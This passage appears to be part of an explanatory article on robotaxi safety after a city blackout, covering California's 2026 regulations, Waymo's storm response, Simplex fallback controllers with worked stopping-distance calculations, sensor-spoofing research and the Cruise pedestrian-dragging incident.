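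California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). According to The Robot Report, companies must provide a two-way link and answer first responders on it within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Digital Policy Alert says the emergency provisions take effect on 1 July. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on the hotline on the night of the blackout, so the 30-second limit is a large change if companies can meet it during a surge in calls.

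The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August it approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission rejected the objection as outside the scope of its review and left road safety to the Department of Motor Vehicles (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A further proposed decision, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), lists issues including exemptions, permits and airports, but not the blackout. Neither the commission nor the department appears to have published a formal finding on who was at fault. The state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction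 zone incidents*).

Waymo's response to a storm on 18 November 2026 gives some indication of how it now handles a citywide problem. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m. Two cars still got stuck on flooded streets. That is far better than the blackout, but Waymo had warning of the storm, which it would not have of a substation fire.

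### A simple controller in reserve

Waymo's cars relied on people when the software's confidence was low, whereas the Simplex architecture relies on a second, simpler program. Lui Sha, an American computer scientist, set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, runs the system most of the time. A monitor checks it continuously and, if necessary, hands control to a simple controller that engineers have proved safe within stated limits. Sha's example is the Boeing 777 airliner, whose new flight controller had a backup based on the older 747's.

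The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose that a car travels at 15 metres per second, that the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and that the monitor checks every tenth of a second. The car needs a clear distance of

$$\frac{15^2}{2\times 5}+15\times 0.1 = 24\ \text{metres}$$

made up of 22.5 metres for braking and 1.5 metres for the time until the next check. If the advanced controller is about to take the car closer than that to an obstacle, the monitor switches to the brakes. It doesn't have to understand why the neural network made a mistake.

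By the same formula, a car that can now trust only a sensor with a ten-metre range can still drive at up to 34 kilometres per hour and stop in time. It could therefore leave a fast road instead of stopping on it.

If the monitor shares the main controller's sensors, false readings can mislead both, as with fallback automation in a power plant. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, or at least a check for missing lidar points such as the one Cao and colleagues proposed. It must also be able to brake without going through the software it is meant to replace.

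### Recovering without the lost sensor

Some researchers want a vehicle to recover automatically instead of just stopping. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects an attack, works out which sensors it has affected, and replaces their readings with estimates based on data recorded before the attack and a model of how the vehicle moves. The researchers tested the system on real and simulated robotic vehicles, including drones, and the vehicles recovered in most cases. The system keeps using the unaffected sensors, which improves on simpler methods that discard every reading once they detect an attack.

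Such estimates get worse with time. Suppose a car two metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.75 metres to spare on each side. If it steers by an estimate one degree off, it leaves the lane after about 43 metres, or 4.3 seconds at 36 kilometres per hour. Braking from that speed at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and ten metres. The car therefore has enough time to stop, and perhaps to pull over, but not to finish the trip.

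A car whose lidar has failed can still estimate its position from a model of its motion, but neither that model nor recorded data can show whether a child has since stepped into the road. To detect that, the car needs a camera or radar that still covers the road ahead. Recovery methods that work for a drone in open air, where the main danger is losing its position or balance, therefore solve only part of the car's problem.

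### When stopping is the harm

When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. This can mean parking at the kerb or stopping in its lane. Smith has argued for a minimum standard under which pausing in live traffic would no longer count if a human driver wouldn't pause there. He says a car that does this while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a human has to be ready to take over.

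An attacker can also exploit the rule that makes a driverless car stop safely. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead makes a fast-moving car brake hard, which may injure its passengers. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) adds that the car behind may run into it, and that a false object at a junction could hold the car there through a green light and cause heavy congestion. Stopping the car this way would be enough for an attacker who wants to block a street or delay an ambulance.

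Moving can be worse than staying stopped, however. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, following a reasonable rule about clearing the lane. It had not detected that the pedestrian was underneath it, and it dragged her along the road. Cruise lost its permit and later closed its robotaxi service.

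The choice should depend on what the car has lost. If lidar points are missing from the road ahead and no other sensor covers it, the car should stop even in a live lane, because driving on could kill someone. If its sensors are working and it is only waiting for a reply, it could wait perhaps a minute, then cross the dark junction slowly if the way is clear or pull into the nearest gap if it isn't.

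The company also has to consider the whole fleet. Other drivers can go around one stopped car, but fifty stopped on the routes to a hospital can lead to deaths, even if each car's decision to stop was defensible. The company could limit how many cars enter an area where requests for human help are rising, which requires nothing from the cars already stuck there. Firefighters also need a way to move a car when nobody answers the hotline, and California's new rules require access to a manual override. The override needs protection because a thief or an attacker could pose as a firefighter.
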